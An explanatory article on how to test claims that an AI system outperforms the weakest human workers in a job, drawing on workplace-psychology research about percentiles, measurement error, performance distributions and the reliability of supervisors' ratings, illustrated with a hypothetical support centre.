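# Judging whether an AI system outperforms the weakest human performers in a role

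## What does it mean to outperform the weakest people in a job?

People in the same job differ in how well they do it, and employers and AI developers now compare AI systems with the lower end of that range. A company may claim that its chatbot handles customers better than its weakest agents, or a developer may claim that its model works at the level of a new recruit. Testing such claims requires measuring how well the weakest people perform and how well the AI does the same work. Workplace psychologists have worked on measuring the weakest people's performance since the early twentieth century, and much of what they learned about errors in those measurements also applies to measuring AI.

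The comparison matters most directly when an employer decides whether to replace staff. Salesforce cut its customer support workforce from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive, and its chief executive credited AI agents with handling "millions of conversations". By July 2026 Uber had cut nearly 10% of its customer service staff as it reorganised around AI, according to IANS's *Uber trims 10 pc of customer service staff amid AI efficiency push* (2026). Only a minority of employers have made cuts on this scale so far. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 service leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 21% said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI. The average cut was 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months. Another survey, from April (Gartner, 2026), found that 31%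 of leaders had made AI-driven frontline layoffs or planned to by early 2027.

Headcount figures don't show that the AI did better work than the people who left, since a firm may cut staff because the AI is cheaper. Some firms seem to have guessed wrong. In the survey that Gibson reports, 7% of leaders had rehired after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, attributes the rehiring to firms cutting staff based on what they expected of the AI, before it had demonstrated anything.

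Far more firms reassign people than dismiss them. In the same survey, 71% of leaders were moving agents into different roles within service and support, so the more common decision is how to assign work, such as whether a refund query should go to the AI or to whoever would otherwise take it. AI developers ask whether a model has reached the level of an entry-level employee, in some cases because they have tied stricter safeguards to that level.

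### Four readings of the claim

A support centre might score each of its 200 agents out of 100 every quarter for the quality of their work, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 68% of the agents score between 60 and 80, and about 95% score between 50 and 90. A percentile is the score below which a given percentage of people fall. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so here it is 57.2, and 20 of the 200 agents score below it.

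Suppose the centre scores an AI system the same way and gets 55. If we take all the scores at face value for now, whether the AI "outperforms the weakest agents" depends on what the phrase means.

| Reading of the claim | Score to beat | Does an AI with 55 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the agent with the lowest rating | about 42.5 | yes |
| Above the 10th percentile | 57.2 | no |
| Better than the average of the weakest tenth | 52.5 | yes |
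| Good enough for the entry grade | 60, if the centre asks that of new agents | no |

The 10th percentile is harder to beat than the average of the weakest tenth because it is the upper edge of that group, while the average lies in the middle. An AI that scores 55 beats the average of the 20 weakest agents, but six or seven of them score higher.

Unlike the other marks, the entry grade depends on the job and not on the current staff. Suppose the centre dismisses its 20 weakest agents. The 10th percentile of those who remain rises from 57.2 to about 61, so an AI that scored 59 drops from above that line to below it without getting any worse. The entry grade stays at 60. Scoring above the 10th percentile also doesn't guarantee acceptable work. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a National Research Council study of how the US military measures job performance, includes an illustrative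 table of 400 imaginary workers, 65 of whom (16%) are in the lowest of four levels, "unacceptable". A system just above the 10th percentile of that workforce would be unacceptable too, whereas in a workforce where only 2% fell short, a system well below the 10th percentile might be fine.

The right comparison depends on the decision. An employer that replaces its 20 weakest agents loses their combined work, so the relevant comparison is the average of the weakest tenth, assuming the employer can identify them. For routing a single query, it is the agent who would otherwise take it. A developer asking whether its model matches a junior employee needs to compare it with the entry standard rather than the worst current employee.

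A percentile is the most informative way to state generally where an AI stands among human workers. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue for something close to this. They object to comparisons with "the average person" or "an expert" because the result depends heavily on who took the test, often a convenience sample of students or crowdworkers. They want an AI's level to correspond to a proportion of the world's population. On their scale, with a base of 10, a tenth as many people would succeed at each step up in difficulty. But the world's population is too broad a reference group for a claim about a job. Employers select and train their agents, so an AI could answer billing questions better than most of humanity and still rank below everyone on the centre's staff.

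### The worst person on the team

In conversation, people mostly compare the AI with the lowest-rated person, as in "it's already better than the worst guy on my team". This standard depends on team size. The worst person on a team of 20 is usually weaker than the worst person on a team of 10, even when both teams come from the same workforce, because every additional member is another chance of a very low score.

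If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 10 people is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 about 1.9. For randomly formed teams of agents like those at the support centre, the typical worst score is therefore 54.6 in a team of 10 and 51.3 in a team of 20. An AI that scores 53 would do worse than the typical worst agent in a team of 10 but better than the typical worst agent in a team of 20. Among all 200 agents, the expected lowest score is about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, which gives the 42.5 in the table.

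The chance that everyone on a team scores above a given level is the share of agents above that level, raised to the power of the team's size. Nine agents in ten are above the 10th percentile, so the probability that the worst performer on a team of 10 is not among the weakest tenth of the workforce is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. For a team of 20 it is 12%. The lowest score also varies between teams, with a standard deviation of nearly 6 points across teams of 10.

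The claim that a system beats an employer's worst agent gets easier to make as the workforce grows, and an employer with thousands of agents can make it about a rather poor system. The 10th percentile doesn't change systematically with the size of the workforce, though a larger workforce allows a more precise estimate of it.

### Scores and true scores

So far the quarterly scores have stood in for performance itself. The standard model in the theory of testing separates the two:

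observed score = true score + error

A worker's true score is the average they would get if they were measured endlessly by the same method. Error is the difference between a single measurement and that average. For example, a call-center agent with a true score of 62 might score 55 in a quarter when an outage led to many furious calls, an error of −7.

In this model, error has no correlation with the true score, so the variances of the true scores and the errors (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to the variance of the observed scores. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences between workers. It runs from 0, where the scores are pure noise, to 1, where they contain no error. OPM, the US government's personnel office, describes reliability in its *Assessment Glossary* as the consistency of people's scores when they retake the same test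 or take an equivalent one.

Even a direct test of practical work can be unreliable. Marine infantry riflemen took hands-on tests of their duties twice, and the National Research Council reports a reliability of 0.73 for land navigation, 0.27 for first aid and 0.20 for one test with the squad automatic weapon. A reliability of 0.20 means that four-fifths of the variation between the riflemen's scores was error.

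This can change the result for the AI with 55. The support centre's scores have a variance of 100. Suppose their reliability is 0.5 (the reliability of supervisors' ratings does fall well short of 1). Then true differences between agents account for a variance of 50, and the true scores have a standard deviation of 7.1, compared with 10 for the observed scores. The weakest agents are therefore closer to the average than their scores suggest. If the true scores are also normally distributed, their 10th percentile is 60.9 (against 57.2 for the observed scores), and the average of the weakest tenth is 57.6 (against 52.5). An AI with a true score of 55 would then perform worse than the average of the weakest tenth, although the observed scores suggested it performed better.

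Measurement error in the human scores tends to make the AI look better in this kind of comparison, because it pushes the lowest scores down further. The lowest-rated agent's 42.5 is probably due in large part to bad luck. The AI's score also has measurement error, and a 55 from thirty test conversations is much less certain than a 55 from thirty thousand.

### What the score stands for

Taking more measurements reduces the error, but the true score is still an average of measurements made by the same method, so it will reflect the wrong thing if that method measures the wrong thing.

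Psychologists call the measure that stands for job performance the criterion. At the support centre it is the quarterly score; elsewhere it might be a supervisor's rating or the number of cases resolved. In 1949 the psychologist Thorndike wrote of an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal that an employer cares about. The National Research Council uses the idea as a reminder that any available measure only approximates that goal. According to the Council, for most of the twentieth century researchers and their clients often settled for loose but convenient approximations, such as training grades and supervisors' ratings. One critic wrote in 1965 that they concentrated "on criteria that are predictable rather than appropriate".

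Validity is the extent to which scores reflect the performance they are supposed to represent. A measure can be reliable without being valid. Average call length is reliable if it stays consistent from one quarter to the next, but the agent with the shortest calls may be hurrying customers off the line.

A criterion can lose validity through contamination, when something other than performance influences the score. If agents on the password-reset queue get easier cases than agents on the outage queue, their scores are higher for reasons unrelated to skill. Raters can also contaminate scores. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching note from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists a supervisor's liking for a subordinate among the things that make ratings less accurate.

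Deficiency is the opposite fault, where the measure leaves out part of the job. A count of resolved cases doesn't measure whether customers trust the advice they got. Leaving out trust could favour an AI. When Gartner surveyed 5,801 US customers in early 2025, 54% said they trusted human agents more than AI for product or service recommendations, and 32% said they trusted AI more.

Neither fault necessarily ruins a comparison. If a scoring quirk adds five points to everyone, including the AI, the ranking stays the same. Similarly, the National Research Council says of hiring tests that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant influence on the criterion is correlated with the test under study, and deficiency is most serious when the missing part of the job is related to what the test measures. At the support centre, a fault distorts the comparison when it affects the AI and the agents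 differently. Sending the AI the easy cases raises its score and lowers the agents' scores, because they are left with the hard ones. Leaving out the ability to calm angry callers matters little unless people are much better at it than the AI.

SIOP lists two further faults, both from a 1950 classification by Brogden and Taylor. One is inequality of scale units, where ten points at the bottom of the scale may represent a much larger difference in the work than ten points near the top. Correcting the units can move an AI from one side of the average of the weakest tenth to the other, but not across the 10th percentile, which depends only on the order of the agents. The other fault is improper weighting of the parts of a score. If a centre gave speed of reply 80% of the weight, an AI that answers at once would outscore most of its staff, however often its answers were wrong.

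## How far below average are the weakest workers?

At the support centre, the 10th percentile is nearly 13 points below the average score, but points on a scoring form don't measure amounts of work. An agent who scores 35 doesn't do half the work of one who scores 70, because zero on the form doesn't mean zero work. To find out how much less the weakest workers produce, researchers need a measure with a true zero, such as the number of items assembled or claims processed.

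*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) reports that the standard deviation of workers' output was about 19% of average output in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. The percentage was considerably higher in sales jobs. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) matches the three levels to unskilled and semi-skilled work, skilled work, and managerial and professional work. If output follows a bell curve, the figures convert as follows, with average output as 100%.

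| Type of work | Standard deviation | Output at the 10th percentile | Average output of the weakest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled and semi-skilled | 19% | 76% | 67% |
| Skilled | 32% | 59% | 44% |
| Managerial and professional | 48% | 38% | 16% |

So "better than the weakest tenth" is a much lower standard in complex work. An AI would need to produce about three-quarters of the average to pass the 10th percentile in an unskilled job, but less than two-fifths in a professional one. These percentages describe quantity, though. A chatbot that handles thousands of conversations at once will beat any human agent on quantity, and the spread among human agents in quality per conversation could be quite different.

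### The shape of the distribution

If the output of managers and professionals followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 48% of the average, nearly 2% of them would have negative output. A count of output can't fall below zero, so the real distribution must have a different shape, at least at the bottom.

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that individual performance follows a power law, or Pareto distribution. In a power law, the share of people who produce more than some amount x is (m/x)^α, where m is the lowest output anyone has and α determines how quickly the upper tail thins out. Most people are near the minimum, and a few produce far more. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared how well a power law and a bell curve fit 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For 25,006 authors in agriculture, a bell curve predicts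 about 35 people with ten or more articles in the field's leading journals, but there were 460. For 3,313 Grammy nominees, it predicts 5 with more than ten nominations, but there were 64.

These samples are a poor guide to weak performers. They included researchers only if they had published at least one article in one of their field's top five journals, and most of the entertainers only if they had received an award nomination, so everyone who tried and failed is missing. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the measures used may have caused the extreme departures from a bell curve. They set out seven conditions for a suitable measure, including that it reflect behaviour and combine many behaviours. According to Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, their key demonstration concerned sampling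 from only the upper tail.

In a normal distribution, about 73% of the people who are more than two standard deviations above the mean are within half a standard deviation of that cut-off, and only 6% are more than one standard deviation above it. Anyone who saw just this group would find most people clustered near the bottom and a few far above them, even though the whole population follows a bell curve.

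O'Boyle and Aguinis had a reason for avoiding ordinary employees' ratings. Employers often tell supervisors to follow a bell curve, or adjust the ratings afterwards until they do, so the ratings would look normal whatever the truth was. A dissertation by Chambers (2016) fits this worry: managers' ratings best fitted a normal distribution, while objective measures tended towards an exponential one, which has a longer upper tail. Aguinis, in *The Nature of the Performance Distribution*, extends the claim of heavy tails to call-centre staff, bank tellers and grocery checkers. But a long upper tail needn't be a power law. In a review of the data, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) found that researchers often can't tell power laws from lognormal distributions, and that the lognormal usually seems to fit better. (In a lognormal distribution the logarithm of output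 follows a bell curve, so output never falls below zero.)

The choice of distribution shape changes the low end a great deal, even if the average and standard deviation stay the same. Here is output as a percentage of the average, for a standard deviation of 48%.

| Shape | 10th percentile | Median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 38% | 100% | 62 points |
| Lognormal | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
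| Power law | 72% | 86% | 14 points |

Under the power law, nobody produces less than 70% of the average, so the weakest tenth are close to the median worker. An AI that improved from 72% to 86% of average output would overtake 40% of the workforce. A modest error in measuring the AI's output could therefore lead an evaluator to mistake an AI that beats only the weakest tenth for one that beats half the staff, or the reverse. With a heavier tail, in which the top fifth of workers produce 80% of the output, the median worker produces about 25% of the average and the worker at the 10th percentile about 15%.

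The bunching depends on the minimum as well as the tail. An exponential distribution that starts at zero also has a long upper tail, but its 10th percentile is only 15% of its median, so the weakest workers would produce far less than a typical colleague. In O'Boyle and Aguinis's data on researchers, the minimum of one article came from how they chose the sample. An ordinary workplace may have a real minimum if the employer dismisses anyone who falls below it, but their data can't show where it is.

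For routine jobs, it hardly matters whether output is assumed to follow a bell curve or a lognormal distribution. With a standard deviation of 19%, the 10th percentile is 76% of average output under a bell curve and 77% under a lognormal. In professional work the figures are 38% and 50%, so an employer would have to check the actual output of its own weakest workers before saying what the AI has to beat.

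### Weak workers who leave before anyone measures them

Employers turn away applicants they expect to do badly, so performance varies less among current staff than it would among everyone who applied. Psychologists call this range restriction. Hunter and colleagues corrected their figures for it, so the percentages above are closer to the spread among applicants than among current staff. The weakest current staff should be nearer the average than the weakest applicants would be.

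The better an employer selects its workers, the nearer the weakest of them are to average. Schmidt and Hunter estimate that structured interview scores correlate 0.51 with later job performance, and that employers typically hire 30% to 70% of applicants. Suppose an employer uses these interviews to hire the better-scoring half of applicants for a skilled job. If applicants' output follows a bell curve, the people hired produce on average 13% more than the average applicant would have. A worker at the 10th percentile of those hired produces about 76% as much as the average applicant would have, compared with 59% for someone at the 10th percentile of all applicants. That worker produces 67% as much as the average person hired.

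More people drop out after hiring. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* lists dismissals during or after probation as one reason the range of hiring-test scores narrows among staff. It also lists promotions of excellent employees and refusals by the best candidates, which remove people at the top. Resignations can remove weak or strong workers. An agent who struggles and leaves after a month may never receive a quarterly score, but if good agents leave for better jobs, weak agents make up a larger share of those who stay.

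Suppose the support centre takes on 100 recruits, dismisses the 10 weakest during probation and scores the other 90. Nine of those 90 fall below the new 10th percentile, as would the 10 who were dismissed, which makes 19 of the original recruits. An AI that scored just below that percentile would still do better than almost a fifth of the people the centre hired. Real employers don't identify the weakest recruits perfectly, so the true effect is smaller. The people who would have failed probation belong in the comparison if the centre is considering the AI as an alternative to recruiting, but not if it wants to replace agents who have been there for years.

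### Good days and bad days

A worker's scores may change from one quarter to the next because the measure is noisy or because the work got better or worse. *The Impact of Job Complexity and Performance Measurement on the Temporal Consistency* (2005), a meta-analysis, treats these separately, as the test-retest reliability of the measure and the stability of the performance. Real changes in performance remain no matter how precise the measure is.

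This means that some of the weakest tenth of the work comes from workers who aren't in the weakest tenth. Suppose the support centre could measure quality perfectly every day, and half the variance in daily scores came from agents' good and bad days instead of from measurement error. The cut-offs would be the same as in the earlier example with a reliability of 0.5: 57.2 for the worst tenth of days, and 60.9 for the weakest tenth of agents, judged by their long-run averages. An AI that scored 59 every day would beat the worst tenth of days but would still rank among the weakest tenth of agents. Even an average agent would score below 57.2 on about one day in 28, so a manager who compares the AI with a colleague's bad day may not be comparing it with a weak worker.

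### What people do and what they can do

People also work differently when someone is watching. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli distinguished typical performance, how people perform day to day, from maximum performance, how they perform at their best. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, give three conditions for maximum performance: people know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to try hard, and the evaluation is short enough for them to stay focused. These pressures are weaker in everyday work, so differences in effort affect performance more. Most situations fall somewhere between the two extremes.

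Klehe and Anderson tested the idea on 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up product prices on the websites of two hardware retailers. The students worked alone, on computers with games and open internet access. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came back and watched them for five minutes. The students found 0.65 correct prices a minute before the visit, 0.87 during it and 0.70 afterwards. They spent 82% of their time on the task while the experimenter watched, compared with 70% before and 59% after.

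Being watched raised output by roughly a quarter to a third. The effect is large, but it comes from students doing a task so dull that eight others walked out. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, describe the earlier evidence as mixed. Two laboratory experiments had found better performance under maximum conditions, another had not, and no field study had compared the averages.

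In the price-search experiment, the standard deviation rose from 0.33 prices a minute before the visit to 0.51 during it. Chance probably accounts for some of the increase, because the typical student found only about four prices in the five minutes. Still, the result doesn't support the theory that being watched raises output most among people who usually hold back, and so brings the low end closer to the average.

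Evaluation also changes which workers are weakest. *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* (Beus and Whitman, 2012) combined earlier studies and estimated a correlation of 0.42 between typical performance, meaning everyday work, and maximum performance, meaning people's best work. If both follow bell curves, only a little over a quarter of the weakest tenth in everyday work are also in the weakest tenth at their best. Some of the others are presumably capable people who don't try very hard. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007), a study of 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees, found that general mental ability was related to maximum performance but not to typical performance. An employer that used a test to find its weakest tenth would therefore mostly pick different people from those who do the weakest work on an ordinary day.

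An AI's test result usually resembles maximum performance. The developer has tuned the instructions, and the test queries are complete and clearly worded, whereas live customers leave out their account numbers and change their minds. The agents' quarterly scores come from everyday calls, including those they took while tired or bored, so comparing the two favours the AI. Suppose an AI scores 60 on the test, and agents would score five points higher on a test than in their everyday work. The AI beats the 10th percentile of everyday scores, 57.2, but not the 10th percentile of test scores, 62.2. The comparison favours the humans if an organisation compares the AI's live service with people's results on a short, supervised test.

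Sackett wrote in 2007 that a fair comparison between typical and maximum performance must measure both reliably, using the same kind of measure, at the same level of detail and at the same point in time. He added that field studies generally don't meet these requirements. A comparison between an AI and the support centre's agents must meet them too, and must also put both under the same working conditions. For an employer thinking of replacing agents, that means live service over weeks of ordinary calls. A developer who wants to know whether a model can do what a new recruit can do should compare the model's best work with the recruit's best work.

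## How consistently do supervisors rate the same worker?

To find the weakest agents at a support centre, an employer has to measure every agent's work. Research on job performance most often uses supervisors' ratings, which depend on the supervisor as well as the worker. If one supervisor gives an agent 52 and another who knows the work equally well gives 66, the employer can't tell from either rating whether the agent is in the weakest tenth.

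To estimate interrater reliability, researchers have two supervisors rate the same workers separately and correlate the two sets of ratings. The true score here is the average a worker would get from an endless supply of suitable supervisors. If the two supervisors' errors are equally large and unrelated to each other, the true scores are the only reason for their ratings to rise and fall together, so

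correlation between supervisors = variance of true scores ÷ variance of one supervisor's ratings

The right-hand side is the reliability, so a correlation of 0.65 means that true differences between workers account for 65% of the variance in one supervisor's ratings. The correlation does not need to be squared.

Suppose two equally strict supervisors each score all 200 agents at the support centre, and the scores follow a bell curve with the usual standard deviation of 10. If interrater reliability is 0.5, the supervisors would agree on which of two randomly chosen agents is better 67% of the time. At 0.65 they would agree about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. (The share is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.) Their scores for the same agent would differ by an average of 8 points at 0.5 and 6.7 points at 0.65. These differences are large because the 10th percentile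 is only 13 points below the mean.

### Why the estimates have risen

For more than two decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers was 0.52. It came from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996), which combined 40 studies of supervisors' ratings of overall performance. When the same supervisor rated the same workers again, the two sets of ratings correlated 0.81, so most of the unreliability came from differences between supervisors rather than from supervisors changing their minds. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability in Supervisor Ratings* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues) quotes a 2014 critique that called ratings "fundamentally flawed" because about half their variance was measurement error.

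Two newer meta-analyses each found an average interrater reliability of 0.65. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou, Sackett and colleagues, 2024) combined 132 samples. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) used only 22 because it required both raters to supervise the worker directly.

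| Meta-analysis | Ratings covered | Interrater reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Viswesvaran and colleagues | 40 studies | 0.52 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 132 samples | 0.65 |
| | managerial jobs | 0.57 |
| | other jobs | 0.68 |
| Speer and colleagues | 22 samples, direct supervisors only | 0.65 |
| | ratings for the employer's own use | 0.60 |
| | ratings for research | 0.67 |

The increase seems to come from how researchers chose and weighted the studies, rather than from supervisors getting better at rating. H. R. Rothstein's 1990 study supplied more than two-thirds of the workers in the 1996 data, and those workers were themselves supervisors. Zhou and colleagues used a weighting method that stops large studies from dominating the average. But Rothstein also found a reliability of about 0.52, so giving that study less weight wouldn't have raised the 1996 average much. The wider set of studies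 and the greater weight on small ones probably account for more of the rise.

Speer and colleagues argue that the older estimates were too low because some studies paired a direct supervisor with someone less suitable, such as a more senior leader. If two raters measure the same thing with reliabilities a and b, their ratings correlate at √(ab). A direct supervisor with a reliability of 0.65 and a senior leader with a reliability of 0.40 would therefore correlate at only 0.51. That figure would understate the reliability of the direct supervisor's rating, which is usually the one the employer uses.

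Agreement also depends on the purpose of the rating. A supervisor whose rating affects someone's pay has reasons to adjust it that don't apply when a researcher collects the ratings in confidence. The gap in agreement between these two kinds of rating may be larger than Speer and colleagues found, since estimates for ratings with official consequences go as low as 0.45. Forms with several questions also tend to produce somewhat better agreement than a single overall rating, at least in ratings for research.

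Because the figures vary so much by type of job, Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating consistency for the particular job or workplace instead of relying on an overall average. A support centre could do this by having two supervisors, both familiar with the work, independently rate the same few dozen agents, although the estimate would be rough with so few agents. Otherwise, 0.6 to 0.65 is a reasonable guess for official ratings of agents by their direct supervisors.

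### What goes into a rating

A low correlation between supervisors' ratings doesn't show what they disagree about. To find out, researchers have several raters judge workers on several qualities and check which ratings correlate.

*Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) uses ratings of 22,420 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager's leadership, technical management and dealings with people, and the managers also rated themselves. Two raters' ratings of the same quality correlated 0.21 on average, while one rater's ratings of two different qualities correlated 0.81. So a rater's score for a manager's leadership predicted that rater's score for the manager's technical work much better than it predicted another rater's score for leadership.

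Psychologists call this pattern halo. A rater forms a general impression of someone, good or bad, and it influences the ratings of separate qualities. Edward Thorndike complained of it in 1920. Some halo may be accurate, since ability and conscientiousness help people with many parts of a job. Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, point out that different facets of performance correlate positively, and that individual raters' halo doesn't fully explain the correlation.

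The same patterns let researchers divide up the variance in ratings. They attribute variance shared by all the raters to the worker's performance, and variance shared only among one rater's marks to that rater. The rest is residual, which includes random slips. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) did this for two sets of more than 2,000 managers, again with seven raters each. In both sets, individual raters accounted for more than half the variance, and the managers' performance for a quarter or less.

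Hoffman and colleagues used a different statistical model, which allows raters at the same level of the organisation to share a view that raters at other levels don't hold. They applied it to their own data and to an earlier dataset covering 2,350 managers. The table shows their results for bosses' ratings alone, next to Scullen and colleagues' results for all raters.

| Source of variance | Scullen and colleagues, all raters | Hoffman and colleagues, bosses only |
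|---|---|---|
| The worker's performance | 21–25% | 10–12% |
| A view shared by raters at the same level | about 8% | 21–30% |
| The individual rater | 53–62% | 43–56% |
| Residual | 11–18% | 13–16% |

Hoffman and colleagues argue that the older method overstates how much of the variance is due to performance when raters' views overlap strongly, as they did here. In both analyses, raters share about a third of the variance, but the analyses differ on how much of that third reflects the worker and how much reflects the raters' positions.

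These shares look much worse than a reliability of 0.65, which leaves only 35% for the individual rater and the residual together. But the studies covered managers, on whom raters agree less, and each score measured a single quality rather than overall performance. In the larger data set, two bosses' ratings of the same quality correlated only 0.28 to 0.36. The rater's share is therefore probably smaller in an overall rating of a support agent. Still, the rater's share in these studies is roughly three to six times the residual, so most disagreement between raters is persistent and asking the same supervisor again wouldn't remove it.

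Jackson and colleagues analysed supervisors' ratings separately. Their first sample consisted of 392 managers at a British manufacturer, each rated by about two supervisors. Even after averaging over all the questions and raters, about half the variance came from differences between the managers and half from the raters. Some of the rater variance came from strict supervisors giving everyone lower marks, but a larger part was disagreement about particular people. An employer trying to identify weak workers could correct for strictness by comparing each supervisor's average marks, but this wouldn't show which of two supervisors is right about a particular worker.

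### Bias or a different view of the work

Two supervisors who persistently disagree about a worker may have seen different parts of that worker's job. Jackson and colleagues give the example of one supervisor who mainly sees an employee deal with clients and another who sees the same employee manage logistics. If the employee is better with clients than at logistics, the two ratings could differ and both be accurate.

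Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, argued that psychologists were wrong to treat such differences as measurement error. Treating the correlation between two supervisors' ratings as their reliability means assuming that supervisors are interchangeable, like two versions of the same test. But supervisors differ systematically, and they showed that the correlation can be higher or lower than the reliability. Murphy and DeShon preferred generalizability theory, which separately estimates how much of the variance in ratings comes from workers, raters, questions and their combinations. Researchers then decide which of these count as error for their purpose.

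Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that Murphy and DeShon had confused reliability with validity, the question of whether ratings reflect performance. They thought the correlation between raters correctly counts leniency, halo, random slips and passing moods as error. They added that if Murphy and DeShon were right, no measurement model would be usable in psychology, a conclusion they called "nihilistic". Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* that generalizability theory was the more general and realistic model.

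There is some evidence that supervisors disagree partly because they see different work. According to Jackson and colleagues, reliability is around 0.80 when two raters watch the same worker at the same time and in the same setting, which is higher than supervisors' usual reliability. But an unusually good or bad day will affect both raters' scores, so 0.80 overstates how well they know the worker's usual performance.

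Economists have found that even generous ratings can be partly deserved. *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* reports that teams whose supervisors gave higher ratings also did better on objective measures. Some of those supervisors were apparently better at getting good work out of people. Adjusting every supervisor's average to the same level would remove that real difference in performance from the ratings. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space, not rater bias* reviews earlier research on ratings by bosses, peers and subordinates, and concludes that the view shared within each group may be equally valid.

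Nobody has measured what share of the rater variance is legitimate. Jackson and colleagues approximated it using figures from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do several work exercises. Differences in how candidates did from one exercise to the next accounted for between 34% and 38% of the variance in those ratings. When they counted the same proportion of the supervisors' rater variance as legitimate, the reliability of overall ratings rose from 0.50 to as much as 0.69 in one sample and from 0.49 to as much as 0.66 in the other. They present this as a theoretical estimate. It relies on a proportion from assessment centres, where exercises designed to differ from one another may produce more variation than ordinary work does.

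Averaging two supervisors' ratings helps an employer identify its weakest workers, whichever side of the dispute is right. If one supervisor hears an agent's billing calls and another hears the outage calls, neither rating alone covers the job, even if both are accurate. If one supervisor dislikes the agent, neither the employer nor the agent should depend on that supervisor's opinion alone. The dispute matters for assigning work, because an AI might do better than this agent on billing calls and worse on outage calls, and an average would hide the difference.

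### Averaging several supervisors

Averaging the ratings of several supervisors leaves the true score as it was, while their separate errors partly cancel. With k supervisors, the error variance falls to 1/k of its size for one. If a single supervisor's ratings have reliability r, the reliability of the average is

R = r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of several supervisors' ratings, where r is the reliability of a single supervisor's rating. If r is 0.65, the average has a reliability of 1.30 ÷ 1.65 = 0.79 with two supervisors and 2.60 ÷ 2.95 = 0.88 with four. If r is 0.52, the older estimate, four supervisors reach 0.81, only slightly more than two reach when r is 0.65. Each additional supervisor adds less than the one before, and five are needed to reach 0.9 when r is 0.65.

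The formula assumes that every additional supervisor knows the work as well as the first. Most agents have only one direct supervisor, so the second rater may rarely hear their calls. The formula also assumes that the supervisors' errors are unrelated. Their errors may be related if both have heard that an agent is difficult, or if both rely on a dashboard that ignores how hard the calls were.

Suppose the correlation between supervisors' ratings is 0.65, but 15 of those 65 percentage points of variance come from a mistake the supervisors share. Performance then accounts for only 50% of the variance in one supervisor's ratings. Averaging the ratings reduces the supervisors' separate errors but not the shared one.

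| Number of supervisors | Reliability according to the formula | Share of variance due to performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 68% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 77% |

With enough supervisors, they would appear to agree almost perfectly, but nearly a quarter of the variance in their average rating would still come from the mistake they share. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because the shared mistake helps make the correlation high.

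Bosses' shared view of a worker, which accounted for 21% to 30% of the variance in their ratings in the data from Hoffman and colleagues, could work in this way to the extent that it is inaccurate. Raters further from the bosses in the hierarchy share less of this view. After correction for measurement error, bosses' general impressions correlated 0.86 with those of peers but only 0.55 with those of subordinates. A support centre checking its supervisors' shared impressions would therefore learn less from a third supervisor at the centre than from someone who works elsewhere and reads a sample of transcripts without knowing the agents' reputations.

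### Self-ratings and output

Workers' ratings of their own performance are a poor substitute for supervisors' ratings, even though workers see more of their own work than any supervisor does. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of 0.22 between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings, across 115 samples and 37,752 people. Correcting for measurement error raised it only to 0.34. At a correlation of 0.22, self-ratings and supervisors' ratings would put a random pair of workers in the same order about 57% of the time.

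Workers in Western samples also rated themselves higher than their supervisors did, by 0.32 of a standard deviation, or about 3 points on the support centre's scale. Comparing an AI's supervisor rating with agents' self-ratings would therefore put the AI at a disadvantage. Adding 3 points to the AI's score would correct for the average difference, but self-ratings would still be a poor way to identify the agents whom supervisors consider weakest.

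Supervisors' ratings also differ from records of results, such as sales. In 1986 Heneman combined 23 studies and found that the ratings matched the records more closely when supervisors compared workers with one another than when they scored each worker separately against a fixed scale. A composite of several ratings also matched more closely than one overall rating. Much of the variation between the studies remained unexplained.

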